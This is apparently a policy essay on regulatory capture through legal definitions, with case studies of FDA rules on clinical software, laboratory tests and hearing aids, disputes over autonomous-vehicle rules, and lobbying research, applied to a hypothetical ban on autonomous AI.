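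1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

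This definition sets out what is permitted, and a product must meet every condition to qualify, so each added condition narrows the exemption. IBM would have done better under Upton's draft. Fierce Healthcare reports that the condition on independent review kept the Act from giving IBM the foolproof immunity it had hoped for.

### One product under the four conditions

A hypothetical program, adapted from one of the FDA's examples, advises hospital doctors on antibiotics for pneumonia. It reads the patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics from the medical record, compares them with a published guideline, and gives the doctor a ranked list of three drugs.

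The inputs are all ordinary medical information. If the program also examined the chest X-ray, it would become a device, because it would be analysing a medical image. It can use the radiologist's written report on the X-ray, because a person has already interpreted the image. The program makes recommendations and leaves the choice to a doctor. If it sent those recommendations to the patient's phone, it would no longer qualify for the exclusion, which covers only advice to professionals.

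Making independent review possible takes more work. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, on what data, and how well it performed. The screen should also show which information about the patient the program has and which is missing. In the example, it might show the date of the guideline, the facts the program matched to it, and a warning that the allergy field is blank. A doctor who knows about an allergy can then overrule the program. A program that displayed only "drug A, 92% confidence" would give the doctor nothing to review. The FDA expects an adequate explanation even if the algorithm is a trade secret.

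The doctor also needs time to review the recommendation. The FDA considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse in an emergency. A version that detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and told the doctor to give a particular drug immediately would fail the review condition, no matter how well it explained the recommendation.

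The FDA interpreted these conditions differently in its 2022 and 2026 guidance. The table shows how each interpretation applies to versions of the program that fully explain their reasoning.

| Version | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks three drugs for a doctor | not a device | not a device |
| Names one drug, the only suitable one | device | device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
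| Names one drug when several would do | device | device |
| Ranks three drugs after reading the X-ray itself | device | device |
| Ranks three drugs for the patient | device | device |
| Detects sepsis and names a drug at once | device | device |

At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a function based on a language model may also meet the review condition if it lets the professional examine the basis for its advice. That could be hard to establish, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The FDA doesn't recommend a particular usability test, but it may ask for evidence if it doubts that doctors can review the advice.

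This condition is better drafted than Alder's "approval of each step", which reveals little about how independently a system works. Under a similar rule, Alder would have to show its clerk the invoice, the order and the reason for matching them, and allow enough time to read them, which might be more than ten seconds. Birch's assistant would still fail because it acts without asking, so Alder would keep its advantage, but only by providing some real oversight.

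### The same words, read twice

Congress did not change the four conditions between 2022 and 2026. The FDA (2022) counted software's output as a recommendation only if it offered options, so a program that named one treatment or gave a risk score for a particular disease was a device. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the FDA had also dropped a lenient policy for some low-risk software, possibly because of concerns about the accuracy of tools built into electronic health records. Those concerns were reasonable, because University of Michigan researchers had found in 2021 that a widely used sepsis predictor from Epic, the largest American supplier of such records, missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

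But requiring a list was an odd way to make software safer, because a company whose program found one suitable antibiotic could add two worse ones and escape regulation. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the FDA had imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). In 2023, a coalition of companies with an interest in clinical software petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance.

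The FDA relented in January 2026. It still treats a program that gives a single answer as a device, but it won't enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It gives examples of such programs but no general test for when a second answer would also be appropriate. Commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. National Law Review links the revision to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI.

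The companies' relief under the 2026 guidance is easy to take away, because a program that gives a single answer is still legally a device. A later FDA commissioner could start enforcing the rules against it without asking Congress, so a company that built its business on the guidance has a reason to keep lobbying.

IBM's request is well documented, but there is little sign that it would have hurt competitors. The exclusion lowered costs for everyone who sold this kind of software. The review condition does favour some designs, because it is easier to explain the output of a program that follows a published guideline than that of a neural network that finds its own patterns. IBM had reason to dislike that condition. It also had limited time to benefit from the exclusion, because it sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

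The safety argument for the exclusion is that a trained doctor decides whether to act on the software's advice, as with a textbook, and that companies can correct unregulated software quickly. The argument against it is that busy doctors follow bad advice. The four conditions only partly address this objection, because the FDA judges whether a product *enables* review. The product keeps its status even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reviewing it.

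### Laboratory tests: the same test, two legal categories

A company can sell a diagnostic test as a kit to hundreds of laboratories. A laboratory can also develop its own test, run it on samples that doctors send in, and sell the results. Both tests may detect the same gene by the same method. For decades, the FDA required clearance or approval for many kits but generally did not require either for laboratory-developed tests. Laboratories had to meet separate federal standards for staff, procedures and accuracy under a law known as CLIA.

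The kit maker's position is very close to Alder's, and its competitor's is very close to Birch's. The kit maker has already paid for FDA review, and the competitor does the same job without that review.

The FDA held that the laboratories' tests were devices but that it had chosen not to enforce the law against them. Laboratories never felt safe relying on that choice. In its *Citizen Petition* (1992), the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara asked the FDA not to regulate in-house tests as devices. The FDA was still defending its view in 2014, when it answered several later petitions. In one reply, it wrote that the definition of a device "clearly includes" diagnostic devices intended for clinical use.

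The biotechnology company Genentech had sent one of those petitions in December 2008. It asked the FDA to regulate every test used to choose a treatment, with stricter rules for riskier tests. In the 31-page petition, summarised in Welch (2009), Genentech argued that doctors were using unverified claims to choose treatments for cancer and other deadly diseases, and that equal rules would remove a disincentive to seek FDA approval.

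Genentech had a commercial interest in these tests. Its breast cancer drug Herceptin works only in patients whose tumours have too much of a protein called HER2, so doctors use a test to decide who gets the drug. CombiMatrix, which ran its own HER2 test, responded by defending its right to offer the test without FDA review. BioWorld reports that CombiMatrix also announced 97% agreement between its results and an established method. Another company, Clinical Data, was studying gene variants that might predict who would respond to Herceptin and to Rituxan, also a Genentech drug. A test that ruled out some patients could cut Genentech's sales, but if the test was wrong, those patients would miss a treatment that might have saved them. Genentech's majority owner, Roche, was also one of the world's largest makers of test kits.

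The editors of *Nature Biotechnology* suspected Genentech of protecting its business. A letter printed with Mertz (2009), in *Regulating laboratory-developed tests*, replied that laboratories were copying tests that other companies had paid to develop and get approved, and compared this to counterfeiting drugs. As evidence of harm, the letter described a doctor who sent his own blood to six laboratories for a vitamin D test. The results ranged from 14 nanograms per millilitre, which would make him deficient, to 41, which would make him perfectly healthy.

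Laboratories also had good arguments. Mertz, writing for their trade association, warned that tests for rare diseases could disappear because there are too few patients to fill the necessary trials or repay the cost. The association asked the FDA to deny the petition, according to BioCentury's *ACLA responds to Genentech petition* (2009). The Association for Molecular Pathology (2009), with about 1,700 members, saw no evidence of systemic problems with laboratory tests. It pointed to New York, which already reviewed such tests and often took many months, sometimes over two years, to approve one. The Coalition for 21st Century Medicine, in a statement published by CLP, objected that Genentech wanted the FDA to act against individual laboratories before it had written any rules. That request looks more like an attack on particular competitors than the rest of the petition does.

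### The 2024 rule and the court

In late 2022, Congress nearly passed the VALID Act, which would have created one system for all diagnostic tests. When it failed, the FDA proposed its own rule. AdvaMedDx (2023), the kit makers' association, agreed that the FDA already had the authority and argued that regulation should depend on a test's risk and not on who made it. The association said the existing split discouraged investment in kits.

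The trade association had mixed interests, because its members sold instruments to laboratories and some had developed laboratory tests themselves. It asked for a gradual transition and supported several exemptions.

The FDA's proposed rule on laboratory-developed tests drew about 6,700 comments, according to *Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices*. Smith, Carricaburu and Genzen (2024) surveyed 503 clinical laboratory workers for *The US FDA's proposed rule on laboratory-developed tests* and found that 8% supported the rule. Among those whose laboratories ran their own tests, 84% expected the rule to cause harm and 3% thought they could afford the FDA's fees. The respondents were customers of ARUP, a large laboratory that the rule would have covered, so the survey is better evidence of the strength of the opposition than of what the rule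 would have done.

The FDA issued the final rule in May 2024. It added ten words to the regulation, defining diagnostic products as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA planned to phase in its requirements over four years, and said it would generally not require review of tests already on the market unless the laboratory changed them significantly. This exception kept useful tests available, but it would also have given established laboratories an advantage over new ones, whose tests would have needed review.

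The laboratories' association and the molecular pathologists sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. According to National Law Review, the court treated devices as "tangible, physical products" and the laboratories' tests as professional services. After *Loper Bright*, the court did not have to defer to the FDA's reading of the law. The government did not appeal, and the FDA then rescinded the rule, according to *LDTs in Flux*.

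Genentech asked for a change in what counts as a medical device, the change would have burdened laboratories far more than kit makers, and the FDA eventually adopted it. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes, at least for the ten months before the court ruled. But the FDA had claimed authority over these tests since at least 1992, and more than 15 years passed between the petition and the rule, so the petition probably had very little influence on the FDA's decision. Genentech's argument that equal risks should be treated equally is also a better reason for a rule than most incumbents can offer.

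The court's distinction could create a loophole in an AI ban. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells the answers could claim to provide a service, while a company that publishes its model's weights distributes something closer to a product. Unless legislators explicitly covered both, the first company might escape a ban that applied to the second.

### Over-the-counter hearing aids: a fight over decibels

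By the late 2010s, five manufacturers made most of the world's hearing aids and sold them mainly through audiologists and other specialists. In the United States, a pair often cost more than $4,000. In 2017, Congress ordered the FDA to create a category of hearing aids that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss could buy in a shop, without an examination. Headphone makers such as Bose could then compete without a network of clinics.

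The law gave the FDA three years to propose rules, but the agency took more than four, according to *Grassley, Warren Praise FDA's Finalized Over-the-Counter Hearing Aid Rule*, from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. The delay protected the established manufacturers, whether or not they had helped cause it.

The Hearing Industries Association, which represents the established manufacturers, then asked the FDA to limit both output and gain. Output is the loudest sound a hearing aid can produce, and gain is how much it adds to the sound coming in. With 25 decibels of gain, a quiet voice at 50 decibels reaches the ear at 75.

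| | FDA's proposal, October 2021 | Manufacturers' request | Final rule, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 115 dB | 110 dB | 111 dB |
| Maximum output with compression | 120 dB | 110 dB | 117 dB |
| Maximum gain | no limit | 25 dB | no limit |

Compression automatically turns loud sounds down relative to quiet ones, and most modern hearing aids have it.

The manufacturers had a respectable safety argument for limiting both output and gain. Very loud sound damages hearing, and a customer who buys a hearing aid in a shop has no audiologist to notice the damage. The output limit alone would not prevent all the harm, because long exposure to sound below the limit can also damage hearing. Without compression, a device with 35 decibels of gain would amplify the noise of a 75-decibel café to 110 decibels for as long as the wearer stayed there, while a device with 25 decibels of gain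 would amplify it to 100. An old rule of thumb also sets gain at about half the hearing loss, so 25 decibels would be enough for most people with mild loss and nearly enough for those at the upper end of moderate loss, around 55 decibels.

A gain limit that was nearly high enough would still have been a problem for new competitors. A device working at its legal maximum would have nothing in reserve for people who needed a little more amplification. Customers who found it too weak might conclude that they needed a prescription hearing aid, which the established manufacturers could go on selling without a gain limit. Compression and a volume control also reduce the danger from loud sound in places like a café, without weakening the device elsewhere. The FDA decided that an output limit was enough protection and that a gain limit could make the devices less effective. It also required every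 device to have a volume control.

### Did exposure defeat the request?

The FDA received more than 1,000 comments in a comment period that closed on 18 January 2022. At the end of June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley, who had written the 2017 law, released a staff report that accused the dominant manufacturers of trying to make over-the-counter hearing aids less effective. It described an organised campaign in which form letters repeated the industry's requests to the FDA and made the concern look more widespread than it was. The senators urged the FDA to reject those requests. The FDA announced its final rule less than seven weeks after the report was released.

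The dates give little support to the idea that publicity defeated the campaign. The FDA had already left out a gain limit in October 2021, before the form letters arrived and eight months before the senators exposed them. Seven weeks is also little time for an agency to rewrite a long technical rule. At most, the report may have made it harder for the FDA to change its mind.

The manufacturers did fairly well on output limits despite the exposure. The FDA lowered the basic limit from 115 to 111 decibels, only one decibel above what they had asked for. Because decibels are logarithmic, this cut the permitted sound power by about 60%. For devices with compression, the FDA halved the permitted power but still allowed five times as much as the manufacturers wanted. Since most new products would have compression, competitors kept most of the output they needed. Many audiologists had also wanted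 a lower limit for safety, so the change doesn't prove that the letters worked.

The hearing-aid case is therefore weak evidence that a request for a technical limit fails once people know who is behind it. The FDA refused the limit that would have made rival products less useful and moved towards the one with the stronger safety argument. It might have done the same if nobody had investigated the letters. The manufacturers' interests were also less united than the campaign suggested, since several later sold over-the-counter hearing aids themselves.

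The new devices went on sale in October 2022. They had been available for less than two years when the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's effects. In *Grassley Welcomes Oversight of Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office blamed the FDA's delays.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Did an incumbent ask? | Did it burden rivals more? | Was it adopted? |
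|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical software exclusion | yes, IBM and others | mostly no | partly, in 2016; the FDA relaxed its reading in 2026 |
| Laboratory tests as devices | yes, Genentech and later the kit makers | yes | yes, in 2024, until a court struck it down |
| Gain limit on hearing aids | yes, the manufacturers' association | yes | no |
| Lower output limit on hearing aids | yes, the manufacturers' association | probably | largely for basic devices, partly for those with compression |

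The software companies asked for relief, and no organised industry stood to lose from it. Patients might lose if the software gave bad advice, but few would ever know which program their doctor had used. Genentech and the kit makers faced a much harder task because they wanted to impose costs on a group that included university hospitals and national laboratory chains. Unlike a start-up in Birch's position, those opponents could afford to fight for decades and eventually to sue.

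The new hearing-aid companies were weaker than the laboratories, and some had no product on the market yet. They still avoided the gain limit, probably because Congress had already decided that the new category should exist. The FDA had to write a rule that made over-the-counter hearing aids useful as well as safe, which gave it a reason to reject a limit that weakened the devices. An AI ban that exempts tools could give its regulator a similar duty to keep useful tools on the market. Without that duty, an official who worried only about danger would find it easy to accept every restriction Alder proposed.

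The result also depended on whether the dispute was over a number or a category. The FDA could grant most of a request for a lower output limit and refuse the gain limit, because each was a separate number with its own evidence. It had much less room to compromise over whether a laboratory test was a device at all. It tried to limit the effect of its rule with exemptions and a four-year transition, but the court considered only whether the FDA had the authority to make the rule, and struck all of it down.

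## Case history: what counts as an automated vehicle

Driving regulation is the closest existing model for a law that depends on how autonomous a system is. In California, a car that steers itself while its owner watches the road is legally an ordinary car, but a company needs a special permit to test a self-driving car on public roads. Companies have fought over who may run driverless taxis, which cars count as driverless and, most recently, which sensors a driverless car must carry.

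### The six levels

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. Its chart explains the levels by what the person in the driver's seat has to do (SAE International, 2021).

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gives warnings or momentary help | drives |
| 1 | steers or controls its speed | supervises constantly and does the rest |
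| 2 | steers and controls its speed | supervises constantly |
| 3 | drives under limited conditions | takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | drives under limited conditions | never has to take over |
| 5 | drives under all conditions | never has to take over |

Responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the car between Level 2 and Level 3. If a Level 2 car heads for a parked fire engine, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the manufacturer has to build a system that detects the fire engine or alerts the driver in time.

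SAE meant the levels as technical descriptions, but California uses a similar distinction to decide a company's legal duties. *California tells Uber to stop rides in self-driving cars* (Pritchard and Liedtke, 2016) reported that a test permit cost $150 and required proof of insurance. Permit holders had to tell the state about every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the public could read these reports. Driver-assistance features needed no permit, and a company that avoided the permit could keep its failures from customers and competitors.

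### General Motors and the driverless taxi

Google helped shape California's original automated-vehicle law. According to Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, that law disadvantaged systems Google wasn't developing, such as automated lorries (Stanford CIS's *California lawmaker pushes for driver-free robot car testing on public roads*). In Michigan, the home state of General Motors (GM), Google was at risk of being disadvantaged.

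In May 2016 Michigan senators introduced a bill, Michigan Legislature's *SB0996* (2016), that would let only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" offer the public rides in driverless cars. GM had contributed to the draft, according to Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles*. A companion bill, Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 997* (2016), defined "motor vehicle manufacturer" narrowly enough to exclude Google and Uber. After the two companies objected, legislators widened the definition in Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), which became law that December.

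| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a manufacturer | a company that has made and distributed federally certified vehicles in the US | also a company that has made certified automated vehicles in the US, driven them 1 million test miles on public roads and obtained $10 million of insurance |
| Which fleets may form a driverless ride network | those in a SAVE project | also those whose cars a manufacturer supplies or controls |
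| Who may run a SAVE project | manufacturers only | manufacturers only, under the wider definition |

The new mileage condition suited Google's self-driving unit, Waymo, which soon reported more than 2.5 million test miles. However, a start-up with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day for 250 days a year, would need two years to reach a million miles. It might instead buy cars from a manufacturer and use the wider definition of a fleet, but then a potential competitor would control its supply.

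Even this reading is uncertain. In Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016), Smith noted that a late draft defined "network" and "participating fleet" in terms of each other. It was unclear whether a driverless taxi service outside the definition would be illegal or would only lack express permission. Services inside it clearly benefited, because the enacted law barred cities from taxing or regulating these networks until the end of 2022. Uber told Fortune (2016) that it still opposed the "anti-tech protectionist elements" of the SAVE bill, but said the companion law resolved many of its objections.

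GM then took the idea to other states. Legislators in four states told the Associated Press that GM lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such bills (Lowy 2017, *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*). GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied that GM had urged them to do so. But the Illinois sponsor, Michael Zalewski, said in Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars* that GM had approached him and "we went from there". His bill, unlike Tennessee's, included the exception for companies with a million test miles.

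Uber, Lyft and Waymo opposed the bills through a coalition that also included Ford and Volvo, two carmakers that the narrow definition would have protected. Volvo had a reason to side with the technology companies because it made the cars in Uber's test fleet. Lyft opposed the bills even though GM was one of its investors. An Arizona state senator said that every company except GM opposed GM's proposal at a meeting about it.

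On safety, Lightsey argued that one company's unsafe car could turn the public against the whole technology. The Tennessee sponsor, William Lamberth, trusted carmakers because they test a vehicle thoroughly before they sell it. That experience matters for brakes and steering, but Uber got the benefit of it by buying finished Volvos, and it is much less relevant to driving software. *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017) cites California's 2016 test reports, in which technology companies drove many more miles than carmakers and their drivers took control less often. Those rates depend partly on where each company tested, so they don't prove that the technology companies had better software, but they do make it hard to defend a rule that shut those companies out.

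The Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), an analysis by Senate staff, records four arguments for the package and one against. They concern jobs, road deaths, older people's mobility and test sites, and none addresses why only manufacturers should run a SAVE project. The law required those manufacturers to keep incident records and accept liability when the driving system was at fault, but legislators could have required the same of Uber.

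Tennessee soon adopted milder wording. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474* (2017) does not limit driverless operation to manufacturers. The car must meet federal safety standards, be able to obey traffic law, reach a safe state by itself if the system fails, and carry $5 million of insurance. These conditions address most of Lamberth's worry and apply regardless of who built the car.

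On the three-question test, GM's request is well documented, and the wording would have burdened its rivals far more than GM. Michigan adopted a weaker version of the restriction, and Tennessee dropped it. These outcomes fit the theory that a company has trouble burdening large opponents. The Michigan compromise was better for Google than for companies too small to have taken part in the negotiations.

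### Uber: a car that needs watching

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that steered, braked and changed lanes by themselves, with an employee behind the wheel. Twenty other companies had permits for such tests, but Uber had refused to apply. California law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's programme, argued that its cars weren't good enough to drive unmonitored and so weren't autonomous. *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (Fortune, 2016) reports that he compared the cars to Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of local drivers used without a permit.

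Within hours, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop the trial. Two days later, the state's lawyers wrote to Uber threatening to seek an injunction (Neri and Tigno, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016). The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles, and Uber ended the trial, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). By March, Fortune (2017) reported, Uber was discussing an application with the DMV.

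In *Uber must follow California's laws*, Smith called Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Companies test driverless cars because the cars can't yet drive safely alone, and the same law required a person to monitor them during testing. If a monitored car fell outside the definition, the testing rules would apply to no cars.

There was also a good safety reason to cover supervised tests. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel was supposed to be monitoring the car, as Levandowski had said people did in San Francisco, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

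Uber asked for an interpretation that would have spared it duties its competitors had accepted. That interpretation would not have raised the competitors' costs, and the DMV rejected it within a week.

### Tesla: Level 2 for the regulator

Tesla later made much the same argument, and the DMV accepted it. In late 2020 Tesla was giving selected customers a test version of software it called Full Self-Driving. It told the DMV that the software couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. Tesla wrote that the software would remain a Level 2 feature even after full release (Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021)).

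DMV officials watched demonstrations of Tesla's software, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and agreed with Tesla that the software was at Level 2, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. They found that the car could not safely complete the whole driving task on its own. The DMV also reserved the right to require permits if the software improved.

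But Uber's cars couldn't drive safely on their own either. Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, distinguishes the level at which a system works today from the level its developer is aiming for. Tesla's software worked at Level 2, but its name and "beta" label showed that Tesla was developing something higher. Smith concluded that Tesla was testing an automated vehicle and needed to follow the testing rules. Unlike Uber's testers, Tesla's were customers driving their own cars, which is not a good reason for lighter supervision.

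The dispute also depended on which edition of the SAE standard applied. Later editions warn that it is "incorrect to classify" a feature as driver assistance just because a person must supervise it during road tests. The DMV's regulations referred to an older edition that lacked this warning. A company that preferred the old wording could benefit simply because nobody had updated the reference.

The Level 2 label didn't exempt Tesla from every rule. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. In December 2025, California's DMV found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026), Tesla avoided the suspension.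 It had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

The advertising case supported Tesla's classification, because the DMV's complaint was that these cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla kept the less regulated category it had asked for, but could no longer advertise as if its cars belonged in the more regulated one. The classification spared Tesla duties that Waymo had to meet, though it didn't raise Waymo's costs.

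### New Jersey's sensor rule

A bill in New Jersey would exclude a competitor's design much more directly. S1677, part of a plan for the state's first driverless pilot programme, would require fully driverless commercial cars to have cameras and two other types of sensor, in practice radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Waymo's cars have all three, while Tesla's robotaxi uses only cameras. Committees in both chambers had advanced the bill by July 2026, according to *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet* (Alvarez, 2026). Similar legislation was pending in New York, according to *New Jersey Bill Threatens Tesla Robotaxi Deployment Over Sensor Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

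There is too little public evidence to know who wanted the clause. The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist who took up the issue after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix, but that ride isn't evidence that Waymo asked for the wording. He told The Verge that the bill was "not anti-Tesla", a remark repeated in Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*. The clause would clearly burden Tesla, but the bill had not passed when these reports appeared.

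The safety case for combining sensors is that one can detect what another misses. Suppose a camera misses one hazard in 10,000 and a lidar misses one in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in 10 million. Thick fog can make both fail at once, so the real improvement would be smaller, but radar works well in fog. ArenaEV reports that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that camera-only driving isn't ready for round-the-clock use in difficult climates.

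Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has insisted for years that the extra sensors are unnecessary. A sensor list can't settle whether he is right, because a car with all three sensor types and poor software would pass while a safer camera-only car would fail. Legislators could avoid choosing a design by setting a maximum crash rate instead.

But a crash-rate rule could also favour the company with the larger fleet. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo has more than 3,500 driverless cars, and at 50,000 miles a year each they would cover that distance in about 17 months. A company with 50 cars would need a century, so it might spend less on buying lidar than on proving its cars don't need it. Regulators could instead count injuries or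 minor crashes, which are frequent enough to compare over fewer miles, though a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths.

### From driving to general software

The SAE levels work fairly well because they all describe one task. General software does many tasks, and the same assistant could draft emails without supervision but need a clerk to watch every payment. The assistant would then have a different level for each task, much as the levels for software agents depend on the user's role. A law could use the highest level, but it would then treat an assistant that files emails unattended like one that moves money unattended. It could instead list the tasks that matter and leave gaps in what it covers.

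Under an AI ban, almost any developer could reuse Uber's argument by saying that its agent makes too many mistakes to work alone and is therefore a tool. Legislators could follow SAE's warning and judge a supervised product by what its developer is trying to build. This would cover a company that used customers to test a future autonomous system, but regulators would need evidence of the company's plans. A start-up that promised investors full autonomy would supply that evidence itself, while an incumbent with the same plans could keep them private.

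Alder could also follow the manufacturer-only bills and propose that only companies with a million hours of supervised operation may sell unattended agents. The rule would sound cautious, and Alder would already meet it through its customers' use. Tennessee's alternative, requiring insurance and a safe response to failure, would be harder to write for accounting software because a car can usually pull over, but an assistant can't always recover a payment it has sent.

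## Systematic studies of lobbying and of firms' responses to legal thresholds

General Motors' bills and the hearing-aid makers' form letters are well documented because reporters, senators or competitors took an interest in them. A request that a legislative aide deleted without comment goes undocumented. The documented cases therefore show that companies sometimes try to exclude rivals through a definition, but not how often they try or succeed.

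News coverage can greatly overstate how often such attempts succeed. Suppose companies make 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, a rate of 5%. If reporters notice half of the successes but only one in 50 failures, they will write about 25 successes and 19 failures. A reader who counted the stories would put the success rate at 57%. Case histories can also miss successes, since the most valuable clause may be one that no competitor noticed in time.

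Some research on AI lobbying has the same weakness. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate influence by reading news articles about major AI events. The resulting list is useful, but it can't show how common any of the patterns is.

### How often lobbying changes policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues set out to study typical lobbying rather than famous cases. They drew organisations at random from the reports that American lobbyists must file, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. The resulting 98 issues, from 1999 to 2002, ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed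 more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for about four years.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The lobbyists' most common goal was to protect existing policy. Those who wanted something new usually failed.

Money made little difference. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is about what chance would produce. Rich organisations tended to attract rich opponents, and businesses were on opposing sides of most issues. They also often worked with much poorer allies. For example, telephone companies paid for the whole of an unsuccessful campaign against a 3% tax on phone calls, and recruited consumer groups and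 Mexican-American organisations to show that the tax affected ordinary people. It was a sincere alliance of the kind Yandle described.

Support from the president's administration mattered more. The administration defended existing policy on 18 of the issues, and policy changed significantly on only one of them within two years.

These results suggest that Alder would find it easier to stop a ban than to get one passed with a favourable clause. But if Parliament did enact Alder's clause, the same inertia would make it hard for Birch to change. The results are less informative about the period when a bill is already moving and its wording is still open. A lobbyist who can't get a law passed may still be able to change a few words in one that is passing anyway.

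The sample also probably includes too few issues handled only by an agency, since the lobbyists interviewed mostly dealt with Congress. Economic theory suggests that companies have their best chance of shaping a definition in such technical agency proceedings. The coin-toss result applies only to new disputes, and Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy may already favour the wealthy because of what they won earlier.

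### Who gets changes to American rules

Studies of agency rules find that business has more influence. American agencies must publish drafts of most rules for public comment before issuing them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

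*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) describes a related study of 40 rules that used the usual, laborious method of having people read each comment, the draft rule and the final rule. They recorded whether the commenters wanted more or less regulation, which changes the commenters requested most, and what the agency did. The final rules tended to move in the direction the commenters wanted.

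Companies can also lobby later, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

A 2026 study by Alexander Love found less influence. It examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups and then rejected them, apparently to prepare for lawsuits. A company whose letter is cited in a final rule therefore hasn't necessarily influenced the rule.

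None of this research proves that businesses caused the changes. An agency might have found a mistake anyway, or accepted a business's argument because the argument was right. Yackee accepts that most of the evidence is observational and that a bias towards business doesn't necessarily amount to capture. Carpenter and Moss also say that who gained doesn't necessarily show capture.

Alder's clause would also mislead a researcher who measured whether a rule had become stricter. "Approval of each step" adds a duty, so the researcher might record that a business had asked for more regulation and got it, which would look like evidence that the company was public-spirited. To find out what Alder had gained, the researcher would also have to work out how the clause burdened Birch.

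### What researchers have measured in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US regulation of general-purpose AI and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
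| Managing information | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect what worried the experts and don't measure how well each channel works. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. A definition written to exclude a competitor was not among their main concerns, perhaps because few AI rules banned anything yet.

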